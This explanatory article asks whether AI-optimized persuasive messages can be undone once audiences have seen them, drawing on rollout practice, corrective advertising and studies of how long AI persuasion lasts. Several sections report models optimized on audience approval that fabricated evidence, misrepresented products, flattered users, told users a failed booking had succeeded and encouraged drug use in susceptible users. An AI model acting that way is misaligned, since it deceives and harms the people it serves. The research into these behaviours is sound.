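# Can AI-optimized persuasive content be rolled back after people have seen it?

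## What would rolling back a message have to undo?

Persuasive content is any message meant to change what people believe, favour or do, such as an advertisement, a fundraising email, or a chatbot's side of a conversation about an election. It is AI-optimized when an AI system writes, selects or adjusts it to raise some measured response. Companies and campaigns often manage the risks of such content as they would those of new software. They try a version on some people, monitor the results, and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Withdrawal can take minutes, but the evidence is mixed on whether it also restores the audience's earlier views and behaviour.

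During the 2024 Summer Olympics, Google advertised its Gemini chatbot with "Dear Sydney", a film in which a father asks Gemini to help his daughter write a fan letter to the athlete Sydney McLaughlin-Levrone. Critics disliked the idea of having a machine write a child's fan letter, and Google took the film off television one week after it first aired (Webster, 2024, *Google scraps its Olympic Gemini ad after viewers revolt*), though it stayed on YouTube. A spokesperson said the ad had "tested well before airing" but didn't say what the test had measured (Axios, 2024, *Google yanks Olympics ad about AI-drafted fan letter*).

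That example involved little harm, but suppose a campaign group tries two emails, each on a different 20,000 of its four million subscribers. In email B, the group claims that a rival's bill would close rural hospitals. Email B gets twice as many clicks as email A, so the group sends it to the whole list that evening. By morning, the group learns that the claim is false. It deletes the web page behind the link and goes back to email A, which completes the technical side of the rollback.

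### Why reverting works for software

The group picked its winner with an A/B test, which randomly shows people one of two versions and compares a measured outcome. Software teams rely on such tests because they are poor at judging which ideas will work. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reported that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measure they were meant to improve.

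In a staged rollout, engineers give the new version to a small share of users, compare its numbers with those of the old one, and widen the share only if nothing looks wrong. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) describes an algorithm that monitors these measures throughout and chooses whether to revert, ramp up or stay. To revert is to perform a rollback, which means withdrawing a message or system version and restoring the earlier one. OpenAI did this with a whole AI model in 2025, when it withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of engineering guidance, gives the example of a faulty release that fails 20% of requests. Sending it only 5% of traffic, instead of all traffic, reduces the overall failure rate from 20% to 1%. Some firms keep the old version running beside the new one, so rollback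 is "a trivial reversal of the router change".

Software rollback works because the old program still exists and because most of the damage consists of failed requests, which stop when the traffic moves back. There are exceptions even in software. arc42's *canary deployment*, an entry in an online guide to software quality, notes that rollback is immediate for traffic, but correctness also depends on what the new version has already written to shared records. A footnote in the Google chapter excludes incidents such as data leaks from the chapter's calculations. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike reverted a defective update after 78 minutes, according to Cybersecurity Dive, but by then computer networks around the world had stopped working. Google's *Release app updates with staged rollouts*, a help page for developers, warns that halting a rollout only keeps the faulty version from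 reaching more people. Those who already have it keep it, and the developer has to ship them a repaired version. The readers of email B are in much the same position, except that nobody can replace their opinions the way a developer replaces a faulty app.

Political campaigns were testing messages and sending out the winners well before they had language models. According to MarketingSherpa (2013), a publisher of marketing case studies, Barack Obama's 2012 re-election team sent draft emails to random groups from its list, picked the winning text, tested three subject lines on it and sent the best combination to everyone else. The team did this nearly every day for months, and its best email raised more than $2.6 million. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes midterm campaigns that now use AI chatbots, which can hold thousands of text exchanges with voters in a day,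 in some cases to change their minds.

Engineers did not design staged release for persuasive content. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (2026) notes that research on staged release covers software judged by engagement or system metrics, and that little formal research has applied it to machine-learning models whose data keep shifting. Persuasive content differs even more from that software because its release is meant to change the people who see it.

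### The argument against relying on rollback

The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A/B tests reward quick, measurable responses.
2. Exposure, meaning one person's contact with a message, conversation or feed, changes the person.
3. Withdrawal changes only what people see next.
4. Some of the harm appears after the test is over, or nobody ever measures it.
5. The ability to revert is therefore weaker protection for an audience than for a piece of software.

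The first premise concerns proxy outcomes, which are quick measures, such as clicks or return visits, that stand in for the outcome that matters. *Introduction and Motivation*, a textbook chapter on A/B tests, says that the measure must be available within the experiment and that the team must believe it drives the long-term aim. That belief can be badly wrong. Kohavi and colleagues describe a bug in an experiment on Microsoft's search engine Bing that gave users very poor results. Queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements. Bing's engineers knew about the bug, so they distrusted the numbers and argued for judging experiments by how often people came back. A better proxy does weaken the first premise. But a false claim that doubles clicks gives a team no similar reason to distrust the numbers, and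 it may well bring readers back.

Premise three is nearly true by definition, and if anything it makes rollback look more effective than it is. McDonald's removed an AI-generated Christmas advertisement from YouTube after three days. TechRadar's *McDonald's pulls AI-generated Christmas ad after backlash over 'soulless' visuals* reports that other people had already copied it and spread it around the internet, so removing it did not even control what the audience would see next.

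The argument therefore depends mostly on premises two and four, which are both empirical. If a message shifts people only slightly, or only for a day, then rolling it back and waiting a little is enough. The conclusion is also only comparative. If the campaign group had caught its error during the test, rollback would still have spared 3.98 million people. The argument applies to the 20,000 people the message had already reached, and to any harm that the test fails to reveal before the message goes to everyone.

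### Four things to undo and three ways back

One subscriber who opened email B now thinks the bill would close rural hospitals, which is a belief (something a person takes to be true). She also likes the rival less, which is a change of attitude (how far a person favours or opposes something, usually rated on a scale). One can change without the other, so she might later accept that the hospitals are safe and still dislike the rival.

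She also remembers the email and has drawn inferences from it. Perhaps she concluded that private clinics must be paying the rival, which the email never claimed. A retraction that deals only with hospitals doesn't correct this conclusion, and the campaign group doesn't know she has drawn it.

A rollback would also have to undo changes to her surroundings. She followed two accounts that the email recommended, and they are still posting. She told her brother, who isn't on any mailing list, so a correction sent to one wouldn't reach him.

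Finally she acted. She gave $20 and cast an early vote. The group can return the money, but nobody can return the vote.

A message's effects can be reversed by fading, correction or compensation. Fading takes the least effort, since people only have to forget or lose interest. Correction means telling people that something they were told was false or misleading, so someone has to find the audience and be believed. Compensation, such as a refund, repairs a consequence without changing the belief behind it. Each works better for some of the subscriber's changes than for others. Her attitude may fade, but she will still be following an account until she unfollows it, and a correction sent to her will reach her brother only if she passes it on.

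American regulators faced this problem decades ago. Warner-Lambert had told consumers since 1921 that its mouthwash Listerine helped against colds, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, found the claim false. An order to stop making the claim would have been the equivalent of a rollback, but the FTC judged that insufficient where a false belief "lives on after the false advertising ceases". It also required the company to state in its next ten million dollars' worth of Listerine advertising that the product does not prevent colds or make them milder. A federal appeals court upheld the requirement, dropping only the words "Contrary to prior advertising". Wright (1977), in *Warner-lambert Company, Petitioner, v. Federal Trade Commission, Respondent*, wrote for the majority that if advertisements left no lasting beliefs, companies everywhere might be wasting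 their advertising budgets. The FTC also had survey evidence. Wright's opinion also quotes a 1975 statute that lets courts order compensation through refunds, the return of property and damages.

One judge dissented because he thought the FTC's power reached only future conduct and that the majority's test would fit almost any advertisement the agency ordered off the air. Corrective advertising has remained an exceptional remedy. In a later case about Doan's back-pain pills, Swindle (1999) stressed in *Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* that the Listerine court had set a higher standard for corrective advertising than for the FTC's more traditional orders.

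### A simple model of what remains

A one-line equation helps to keep the quantities apart:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·m(t)

Here x is how far the audience has shifted. Researchers measure such a shift as a persuasive effect, which is the difference in average outcome between people exposed to persuasion and a comparison group. They can express it in points on a 0–100 scale. The number of exposures per person in a given week is m, and b is the number of points that one exposure adds. Retention, a, is the share of the shift that remains a week later.

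Rollback sets m to zero. After that, x is multiplied by a each week, so a share of aⁿ remains after n weeks. Say b is 5 and a is 0.8. A single email moves the audience by 5 points, and about 2 points are left four weeks later. If the group had instead sent one every week for many months, the shift would have levelled off near b/(1−a), or 25 points. Four weeks after rollback, about 10 points would remain, twice the initial effect of a single email.

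Surveying people right after exposure estimates b, the immediate shift, but not a, the share of the shift that remains from one week to the next. Two emails with the same b would score the same on such a survey. But if a is 0.5 for one and 0.95 for the other, then eight weeks after rollback, less than 1% of the first email's shift would remain, compared with 66% of the second's.

Actions add up, even as x fades. If the donations in any week are proportional to the shift and a is 0.8, the donations after a rollback eventually total five times those of the first week, and that total remains after x has faded to zero. A correction would enter the equation as an extra push on x in the opposite direction, while compensation would not enter it.

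The equation is only an aid to thinking, and it assumes that a is the same for everybody and in every week. If people lose most of the shift within days and keep the rest, a value of a fitted to the first two weeks will greatly overestimate their recovery. The assumption that m falls to zero is also shaky, because people may still see copied videos and posts from accounts they have newly followed. An audience may recover more easily than a computer in one respect, because a shift in opinion can shrink without anyone's help, while a corrupted database record has an a of exactly 1 and stays wrong until somebody repairs it. Studies of conversations with AI systems disagree on how much of the shift fades.

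### Why medicine waits for a washout

Medical researchers face the same difficulty in crossover trials, where each patient receives two treatments, one after the other, and serves as their own comparison. *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* explains that if the first treatment is still working when the second begins, the result mixes the two, a problem called carryover. Researchers usually address this with a washout period, a gap that lets the first effect disappear. For substances with a measurable half-life, *Methodological Aspects in Randomized Clinical Trials of Nutritional Interventions* gives the usual recommendation of at least five half-lives, which leaves about 3% of the original amount. For an audience with an a of 0.8 per week, that would mean waiting more than fifteen weeks.

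*Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* reserves the crossover design for stable conditions and for treatments whose effect disappears relatively soon after withdrawal. Persuasion is a poor candidate by that standard. Nobody knows in advance how long a message's effect will last, participants may still remember the first message when they read the second, and a vote can't be taken back once it is cast. Researchers who study persuasion therefore usually assign people at random to read either the message or something unrelated, then compare the two groups' averages. This gives a clean estimate of the persuasive effect because nobody has to return to their starting point. But if the experiment measures people only once after they read the message, it provides no evidence that anyone would return to it.

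Web companies have had to learn about washout because they use the same people for one experiment after another. At Bing, Kohavi and colleagues ran an experiment for 47 days, then switched it off and kept tracking how often people in each group visited. The groups continued to differ until about the third week. In another experiment, a bug gave some users a very bad experience, and three months later their visits had still not fully recovered. Visits to a search engine are very different from political beliefs, so these figures do not carry over to email B. But they do show that effects on people can last for weeks or months after engineers reset a system, which they can do at once. The Bing team proposed reshuffling users at random before each new experiment, so that leftover effects fall evenly on both sides. That keeps the next comparison fair but does not help the people who had the bad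 experience.

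## How do fast tests make AI-written messages more persuasive?

The campaign group compared only two emails because a person had to write each one. An AI language model can write two hundred in minutes, so the group can run repeated tests instead of just one. The model generates variants, the group shows each to a random sample of subscribers, and software scores the responses. The group then sends the best variant to everyone or uses it as the starting point for another round.

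Testing more drafts helps even if the model writes no better than a person. Suppose the drafts' effects on readers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the test measures each effect perfectly. The better of two drafts then beats the average draft by about 0.6 points, and the best of fifty by about 2.2. The gain is smaller in real tests because the more drafts a team compares, the more likely it is that the apparent winner was partly lucky.

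*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of this kind at Meta, which owns Facebook. A language model rewrites a human-written advertisement in five ways. A second model, trained on the results of earlier A/B tests, ranks the five by predicted performance. The language model receives the ranking and writes five more. The second model then ranks all ten, and a person reviews the best one from each of many such runs. In the main experiment, Meta showed real users 40 of these AI-refined ads and 10 human-written ones. The best AI-refined ad got 45.1% more engagement than the best human-written one, and AI-refined ads took the top six places.

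Some of that lead comes from there being more AI-refined ads. If the two groups had been equally good, the 40 AI-refined ads would still have taken all six top places about a quarter of the time. Two further experiments produced leads of 46.7% and 36.2%, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole lead, but these figures compare the best ads in each group rather than typical ones.

The ad that the ranking model placed first finished 43rd out of 50. Software could suggest promising ads but couldn't pick the winner, so Meta had to show all fifty to people to find it. In any loop that relies on live responses, bad variants likewise have to reach an audience before anyone learns that they are bad.

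### From picking winners to training on them

In a plain A/B test, each version keeps its share of the audience until the end, when the team chooses one. Meta instead used a bandit algorithm, which shifts traffic towards the leading versions during the test. The algorithm it used, Thompson sampling, gives every ad an equal share of the first batch of viewers, then calculates which click rates are plausible for each ad. If all rates are assumed equally likely at the start, the plausible rates after s clicks from n viewers follow a Beta(1+s, 1+n−s) distribution, which narrows as n grows. Each ad's share of the next batch is the probability that it has the highest click rate. If one ad has 30 clicks from 1,000 viewers and its only rival has 45 from 1,000, the rival has about a 96% chance of having the higher rate, so it gets about 96% of the next batch.

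Advertisers like bandit tests because they lose fewer clicks to weak ads. But these tests can be worse for the audience than an even split, because a bandit would soon have sent email B to most of the remaining test readers, before anyone had checked its claim.

Reinforcement learning, unlike the other two methods, changes the model that writes the messages, making it more likely to produce the kind of text that scored well. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes its use in a Meta tool that suggests new wordings to advertisers. The team took pairs of past ads that differed only in their text, noted which had the higher click rate, and used these comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts how well a piece of text will do. The language model then wrote ads, the reward model scored them, and training pushed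 the language model towards higher scores, with penalties for long text and for straying too far from its earlier output.

In a ten-week A/B test in early 2024, Meta compared the resulting model, AdLlama, with one trained only to imitate curated ads. The test covered 34,849 American advertisers. Click rates were about 3.3% with AdLlama and 3.1% with the other model, a relative gain of 6.7%, though given the standard error, the plausible range is about 1% to 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations. The loop ran only once, on old data, and advertisers still chose which suggestions to publish. Jiang and colleagues call clicks a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal.

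Going back to the earlier model would stop AdLlama from writing more ads, but advertisers could still be running ads it had already written.

### What each method adds to political persuasion

Neither of these ad experiments measured what people believed. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence on attitudes. Across three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten messages with a model trying to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The comparison group had no persuasive conversation.

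The team built its own loop that used attitude change as the score. It trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the person's attitude. At each turn, the language model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest prediction. The team also tried fine-tuning, which trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. Both methods are forms of post-training, which is anything developers do to a model after its initial training on general text.

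A language model with web search rated the accuracy of the claims, and its ratings agreed well with those professional fact-checkers gave to a sample of them.

| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model, open-source models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Fine-tuning, open-source models | +0.26 (not distinguishable from zero) | +4.89 |
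| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Prompt asking for facts and evidence | +2.29 over a basic prompt | −16 for the March 2025 GPT-4o, compared with other prompts |
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | +1.59 | Rose with size when post-training was the same |
| Personalization | +0.43 | No separate figure |

The reward model raised the persuasive effect of a small open-source Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group without much money could therefore produce messages that persuasive. The same method added only 0.63 points to commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models produce more consistent replies. That would explain the smaller gain, because picking the best draft helps less when the drafts are similar.

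Personalization had little effect, although it features in many warnings about AI persuasion. The team gave models people's initial views and reasons, and in some versions their age, gender and party, but no version added more than a point.

The most effective changes mostly led the models to make more factual claims. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Across all conversations, 81% of claims were accurate. The team estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would shift people's views by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average condition.

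One of the experiments suggests that the falsehoods weren't what made the messages persuasive. When the team told a large Llama model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but it persuaded no better. The inaccuracy of the optimized messages seems to have been a by-product of packing in more claims. Optimizing for persuasion didn't specifically favor false claims, but the score didn't penalize them either.

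An email is also less persuasive than a conversation. GPT-4.5 shifted people's views 52% more in conversation than with a 200-word message.

### AI against champion debaters and canvassers

In four later experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave AI models the facts-and-evidence strategy that had been most persuasive in 2025 and tested them against skilled people (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). Starting one study with the best strategy from the last is a slow version of the same loop.

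AI moved people 4.6 points further than the 56 debaters did, even though the debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. All of them had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters then practised against the AI for two four-hour sessions and saw what it would have written in their place, but they improved by 1 point, which could have been due to chance. AI also beat 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, by 5.9 points, and ordinary online workers by 8.2. A separate experiment on charitable donations also favoured AI.

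The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. So the team also tested a version of the AI that wrote messages of human length at human speed. Under those limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7.

Slowing the AI down also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The relationship is logarithmic, so an increase from 10 claims to 20 is associated with about as much extra persuasion as an increase from 20 to 40. This is a correlation between groups, since nobody randomly assigned the number of claims alone. The slower AI also differed in length and speed.

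Counting only accurate claims predicted persuasion less well, at 75%. The share of a partner's claims that were false also had almost no relation to whether participants felt that the partner had lied or made things up. This is a serious problem for a test that scores messages by the audience's response, because people can't mark a message down for errors they don't notice.

### Why the winning message may be false or flattering

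A writer who must stick to the truth has fewer messages to choose from than one who doesn't, so the best true message can at most match the best message overall. Whether the top-scoring message is false depends on how well false messages score and how readily a model produces them. Several teams have studied this by training models on an audience's approval and checking what else changed.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained a small language model to play the prosecutor in criminal trials from the records of London's Old Bailey court. A larger model played a juror, who in the harder version began with only a 10% belief in conviction. The prosecutor's reward was the change in the juror's belief, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the team could count the prosecutor's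 fabrications. In the harder version, these rose from about one per case to more than six over 100 training steps.

Misrepresentation, pressure and invented evidence were among the tactics associated with the largest shifts in belief. Logical argument was also effective, and the reward did not distinguish it from these tactics. Some of the invented evidence probably came from errors rather than lies, since the trained models also got worse at recognizing, when asked directly, that the evidence did not support a claim. The best remedy combined guidance on honest tactics, a few honest examples and a penalty for dishonest tactics. Training a model to detect fabrications did not reliably make it more honest.

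A claim may persuade an AI juror but not a person. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) also relied on simulated audiences, but checked one result with people. El and Zou trained two models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, training them on whichever of two versions the simulated audience preferred. Harmful content became more common in nine of ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One model began to describe a watch case as silicone, a material the product description never mentioned.

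The rates were mostly low, however. The largest relative increase was in one model's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The other model's share fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Human participants preferred the trained version of one model's sales pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, although misrepresentation in that model's pitches had risen only from 2.3% to 2.6%. Training made the other model's pitches barely more persuasive to simulated customers, but misrepresentation in them still rose from 0.9% to as much as 1.4%. Some of the increase in misrepresentation may therefore come from the training process itself, not from the audience preferring false claims.

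Meta's AI chatbot lets people attach a heart to a reply. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict these hearts and combined its predictions with scores for helpfulness and safety. When they gave hearts the most weight, hearts rose by 28% in a live A/B test, but the chatbot's helpfulness score fell by 16% in offline tests. With less weight on hearts, hearts rose by 9.7% and helpfulness fell by 4%. The chatbot became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. It also said "bye" in 2.8% of replies, up from 0.7%, because people often leave a heart when a conversation ends. The team found that the reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, so a friendly but incorrect answer could score well.

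Users may also reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on ratings from simulated users. It learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through when they couldn't see the error, and to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted to hear that it was fine. When only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the chatbot identified them from cues in their background and gave nearly everyone else sound advice.

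The team designed those artificial users to be exploitable, so we can't infer from the experiment how common such people are. But ratings from real people have some of the same weaknesses, because people like hearing that they are right and usually rate advice before they know how it turned out.

### Selecting for users who come back

A company might favour flattery without training its chatbot on anyone's reactions, according to an argument from an online AI safety forum. Developers update their chatbots many times a year and test updates on some of their users first. If they release only the updates that keep people coming back, then over time they select for whatever has that effect. Some of these updates will make the chatbot more useful. Others may make it agree more, end its answers with needless questions, or hide its ignorance to keep the user from trying a competitor.

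The argument's author concedes that each test provides little optimization power, since it gives only a yes or no on one update, and doubts that such tests had done much to shape chatbots by late 2025. The concession seems right, because a yes or no carries at most one bit of information. By comparison, choosing the best of fifty ads carries up to 5.6 bits, and Han and colleagues trained their reward model on a million labelled examples.

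The worry is more serious when a company trains on return visits, or on something correlated with them. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) went further, training reward models for an app called Chai on signs of engagement, such as whether the user kept talking after a reply. The app then generated several replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. In live A/B tests, conversations became up to 70% longer and user retention rose by more than 30%.

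Optimizing for Chai's score made conversations longer, while optimizing for hearts made Meta's chatbot say goodbye too soon. Both companies wanted satisfied users, but how their chatbots behaved depended on the proxy each company used for satisfaction. OpenAI's early A/B tests of the flattering version of GPT-4o had also looked favourable.

### Who took part and what the tests measured

The participants in both sets of political experiments were paid volunteers. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average in the 2025 experiments and typically 14 in the 2026 comparison with debaters. People in the earlier experiments averaged seven exchanges, though they could stop after two and still be paid, so the conversations evidently held their interest. But Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear how many people would choose to have demanding political discussions with an AI system in ordinary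 life. Most of the campaign group's four million subscribers would probably give an email a few seconds, if they opened it at all. In the 2026 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues add that online messages tend to differ far more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive they are.

Meta's ad loops ran on clicks and engagement, which a campaign can measure quickly. The political experiments used ratings of agreement, which a campaign would have to collect by surveying its readers. A loop that runs on clicks could become very good at getting clicks while changing few minds. Email B's doubled click rate, for example, doesn't measure how many readers believed the claim about hospitals. Even the ratings of agreement came straight after the conversation, and when the researchers went back to participants one to ten months later, more than half of the effect had gone.

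## Do the effects fade once exposure stops?

Most of the effect of a persuasive conversation with an AI system fades on its own within months. This is the best reason to doubt the argument against relying on rollback, but it holds only if the effect fades soon enough, and far enough, that the remaining shift in people's views doesn't matter.

Many experiments have not tested whether the effects fade, including *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of how 1,035 people's beliefs changed in conversations with a chatbot. Several other teams have followed up with their participants to find out.

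### What people thought weeks or months later

Hackenburg and colleagues measured attitudes again one month after some of their 2025 conversations about British politics. By then, 36% of the persuasive effect remained for conversations about ten selected issues and 42% for conversations about a wider range of issues.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot argue for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 American election. The two groups' preferences then differed by about 3 points, and the team estimates that 34% of the change remained more than a month later. The paper describes a follow-up only for this experiment, so it has no retention figures for similar experiments in Canada and Poland, where AI moved voters further.

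*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found no detectable fading ten days or two months after participants talked with an AI. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo tried to refute that evidence. Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in a comparison group that talked about something neutral. The best estimate of the further change in belief over the next two months was 0.03 points, give or take about 2.3.

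The longest follow-up comes from the contests between AI and human persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the participants to rate the same political issues again, and 2,782 did, a median of ten months after their conversations. AI's effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

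AI therefore kept about 14% of its effect and the humans about 5%, but the gap could be due to chance. If the humans had also kept 14%, they would have had about 1 point left, well within the margin of error. AI was still 1.5 points ahead of the humans, perhaps largely because it had started so far ahead.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. A chatbot then argued for a milder judgment if someone's rating was above the middle of a nine-point scale, and for a harsher one if it was below. When 47 of the participants returned about two weeks later, their judgments were still shifted. The sample is too small to tell whether the effect grew or stayed the same. The abstract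 describes it as strengthening because the standardized effect sizes were larger at follow-up, but the follow-up ratings did not differ significantly from the immediate ones, and only 26 people contributed to the result for harsher judgments. The chatbot had also slightly changed how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers, but on the overall measure that effect had vanished by the follow-up.

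| Study | Delay | Immediate effect | Remaining effect | Sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025: political attitudes | 1 month | About 9 points | 36% and 42% of it | UK adults from an experiment with 29,560 participants |
| Lin and colleagues: candidate preference | More than 1 month | About 3 points | 34% of it | About 2,300 Americans, of whom 84% returned |
| Costello and colleagues: conspiracy beliefs | 10 days and 2 months | 16.8 points | No detectable loss | About 760 American believers, of whom 86% returned |
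| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026: AI persuaders | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 2,782 people, including those who talked with humans |
| The same study: human persuaders | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (undetectable) | As above |
| Teng and colleagues: moral judgments, nine-point scale | 14 to 16 days | 1.25 harsher, 0.50 milder | 1.48 harsher, 0.67 milder | 47 of 53 people returned |

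Two weeks is too short to show much about whether effects fade. If people kept 40% of a shift after a month and lost it at a steady rate, they would still have about two-thirds of it after two weeks, and a small experiment could easily fail to detect the loss. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports "no detectable attenuation" after 14 days among 400 people, some of whom an AI had guided through reflection on the limits of their knowledge. The estimated effect was the same both times, but the margin of error includes a loss of almost half.

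*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) also followed people for two weeks. Among those who had talked with a chatbot that favoured moral duties, the shift partly faded but did not disappear. Among those whose chatbot favoured good outcomes, the shift did not change significantly. The paper suggests that persistence may depend on the moral principle, but each group had only about 60 people, so the difference may be due to chance.

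The conspiracy study is harder to dismiss because it lasted two months and had a small margin of error. It measured belief in a factual claim, whereas the political experiments measured attitudes. Its participants had also presented their own evidence and received a reply to it, which may have left them with little reason to return to the theory. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other. The study also tested removing false beliefs, and a false belief planted by a message may not last as long. If it does, the readers of email B could go on believing that the bill would close rural hospitals long after they had stopped disliking the rival for it.

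### Who came back, and whom to compare them with

Some participants never answer the second survey. This attrition distorts the result if the people who return differ from those who don't. For example, people who enjoyed talking with the chatbot may be both easier to persuade and more willing to take another survey, which would make the effect look more durable than it is. A referee raised a related worry in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the published reviews of the American election study, and asked how many people had dropped out after a month.

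As a severe test of how much dropout could matter, Lin and colleagues assumed that every missing participant had fully returned to their original view, which reduced retention from 34% to 25%. Costello and colleagues made the same assumption about their missing 14% and still found an effect of 12.7 points. About three in ten of the original participants were missing from the ten-month follow-up. If all of them had fully reverted, AI's remaining effect would be roughly 1.3 points instead of 1.9. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people returned at similar rates whether they had talked with an AI or a human, and that AI's lead survived their checks for selective dropout. They had registered a plan in advance for the original experiments but not for the follow-up.

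A follow-up also needs a control group, because opinions change for other reasons. A scandal or a budget can shift public opinion of a policy within ten months. If researchers resurvey only the people they tried to persuade, they may mistake that shift for the persuasive effect fading or persisting.

In the Hong Kong data, a chatbot that argued for milder judgments lowered ratings by 0.47 points, both immediately and two weeks later, after subtracting the drift seen with a neutral chatbot. Without that adjustment, the drop grew from 0.50 points to 0.67. But participants' ratings of scenarios they had discussed with the neutral chatbot also fell, by 0.03 points at first and 0.20 by the follow-up.

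Even in a study with a control group, the measured effect can shrink without anyone returning to their earlier views. Some of the control group may meet the same arguments in the news and move towards the persuaded group, which would narrow the difference between the two.

The 34% figure for American voters doesn't come from a comparison of groups. Lin and colleagues fitted this equation to the people who returned:

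later change = c + b × immediate change + d × initial preference

Both changes are measured from the person's preference before the conversation, and b is the estimated share of the immediate change that remained. If people who had moved 10 points were typically still 3.4 points from where they started, b would be 0.34. The team chose this method because it better detects small remaining effects. In its simulations, the method detected persistence in 85% of cases, while comparing the two groups detected it in 41%.

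The equation shows whether shifts in people's views lasted, whatever caused them. It would also count a participant who shifted because the survey made her think harder about the election. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the method is correlational, but think other causes are an unlikely explanation because only about eight minutes separated the first two ratings. When they compared the groups directly, the remaining effect on candidate preference was an estimated 26% of the original and could have been zero. The groups still differed by about 3 percentage points in the share of people who said they would vote for Harris, but not in the share who said they would vote for Trump. This makes the American study weaker evidence of a lasting effect than the British ones.

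### A quick loss and a slow remainder

After ten months, 1.9 points of AI's 12.9-point shift remained, or about 14%. If the audience had kept 40% of the shift from each month to the next, in line with the one-month follow-ups, only about 0.01% (0.4¹⁰) would have remained, or about a thousandth of a point.

The margin of error doesn't explain the gap. Even the bottom of the plausible range, 0.4 points, is about 3% of the original effect. If the effect faded at a constant rate, people would have to retain about 70% of it from each month to the next to have 3% left after ten months. They retained only 36% to 42% after the first month.

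This suggests that part of the shift fades quickly and the rest slowly. The simplest version treats the slow part as permanent:

share left after n months = r + (1 − r)·fⁿ

r is the share of the shift that lasts, and f is the fraction of the fading part that survives each month. If r is 0.14 and 40% of the whole shift is left after one month, f is about 0.3, so the fading part halves about every two and a half weeks. Under the medical rule of waiting five half-lives, the wait would be about three months. This normally leaves about 3% of an effect, but here about 17% would remain because the lasting 14% doesn't fade.

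These figures come from different studies, so the calculation is only suggestive. The people in the one-month follow-up had talked with GPT-4o, while those in the ten-month follow-up had mostly talked with newer models and about other issues. Perhaps the effect of the newer models faded more slowly from the start. There is also no evidence that the remaining effect is permanent. The curve 0.4 × n^(−0.46), where n is the number of months, also gives 40% after one month and 14% after ten, but it keeps falling and reaches about 9% after two years. Follow-ups of the same people at several dates could show which curve is more accurate.

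### Television advertisements fade faster

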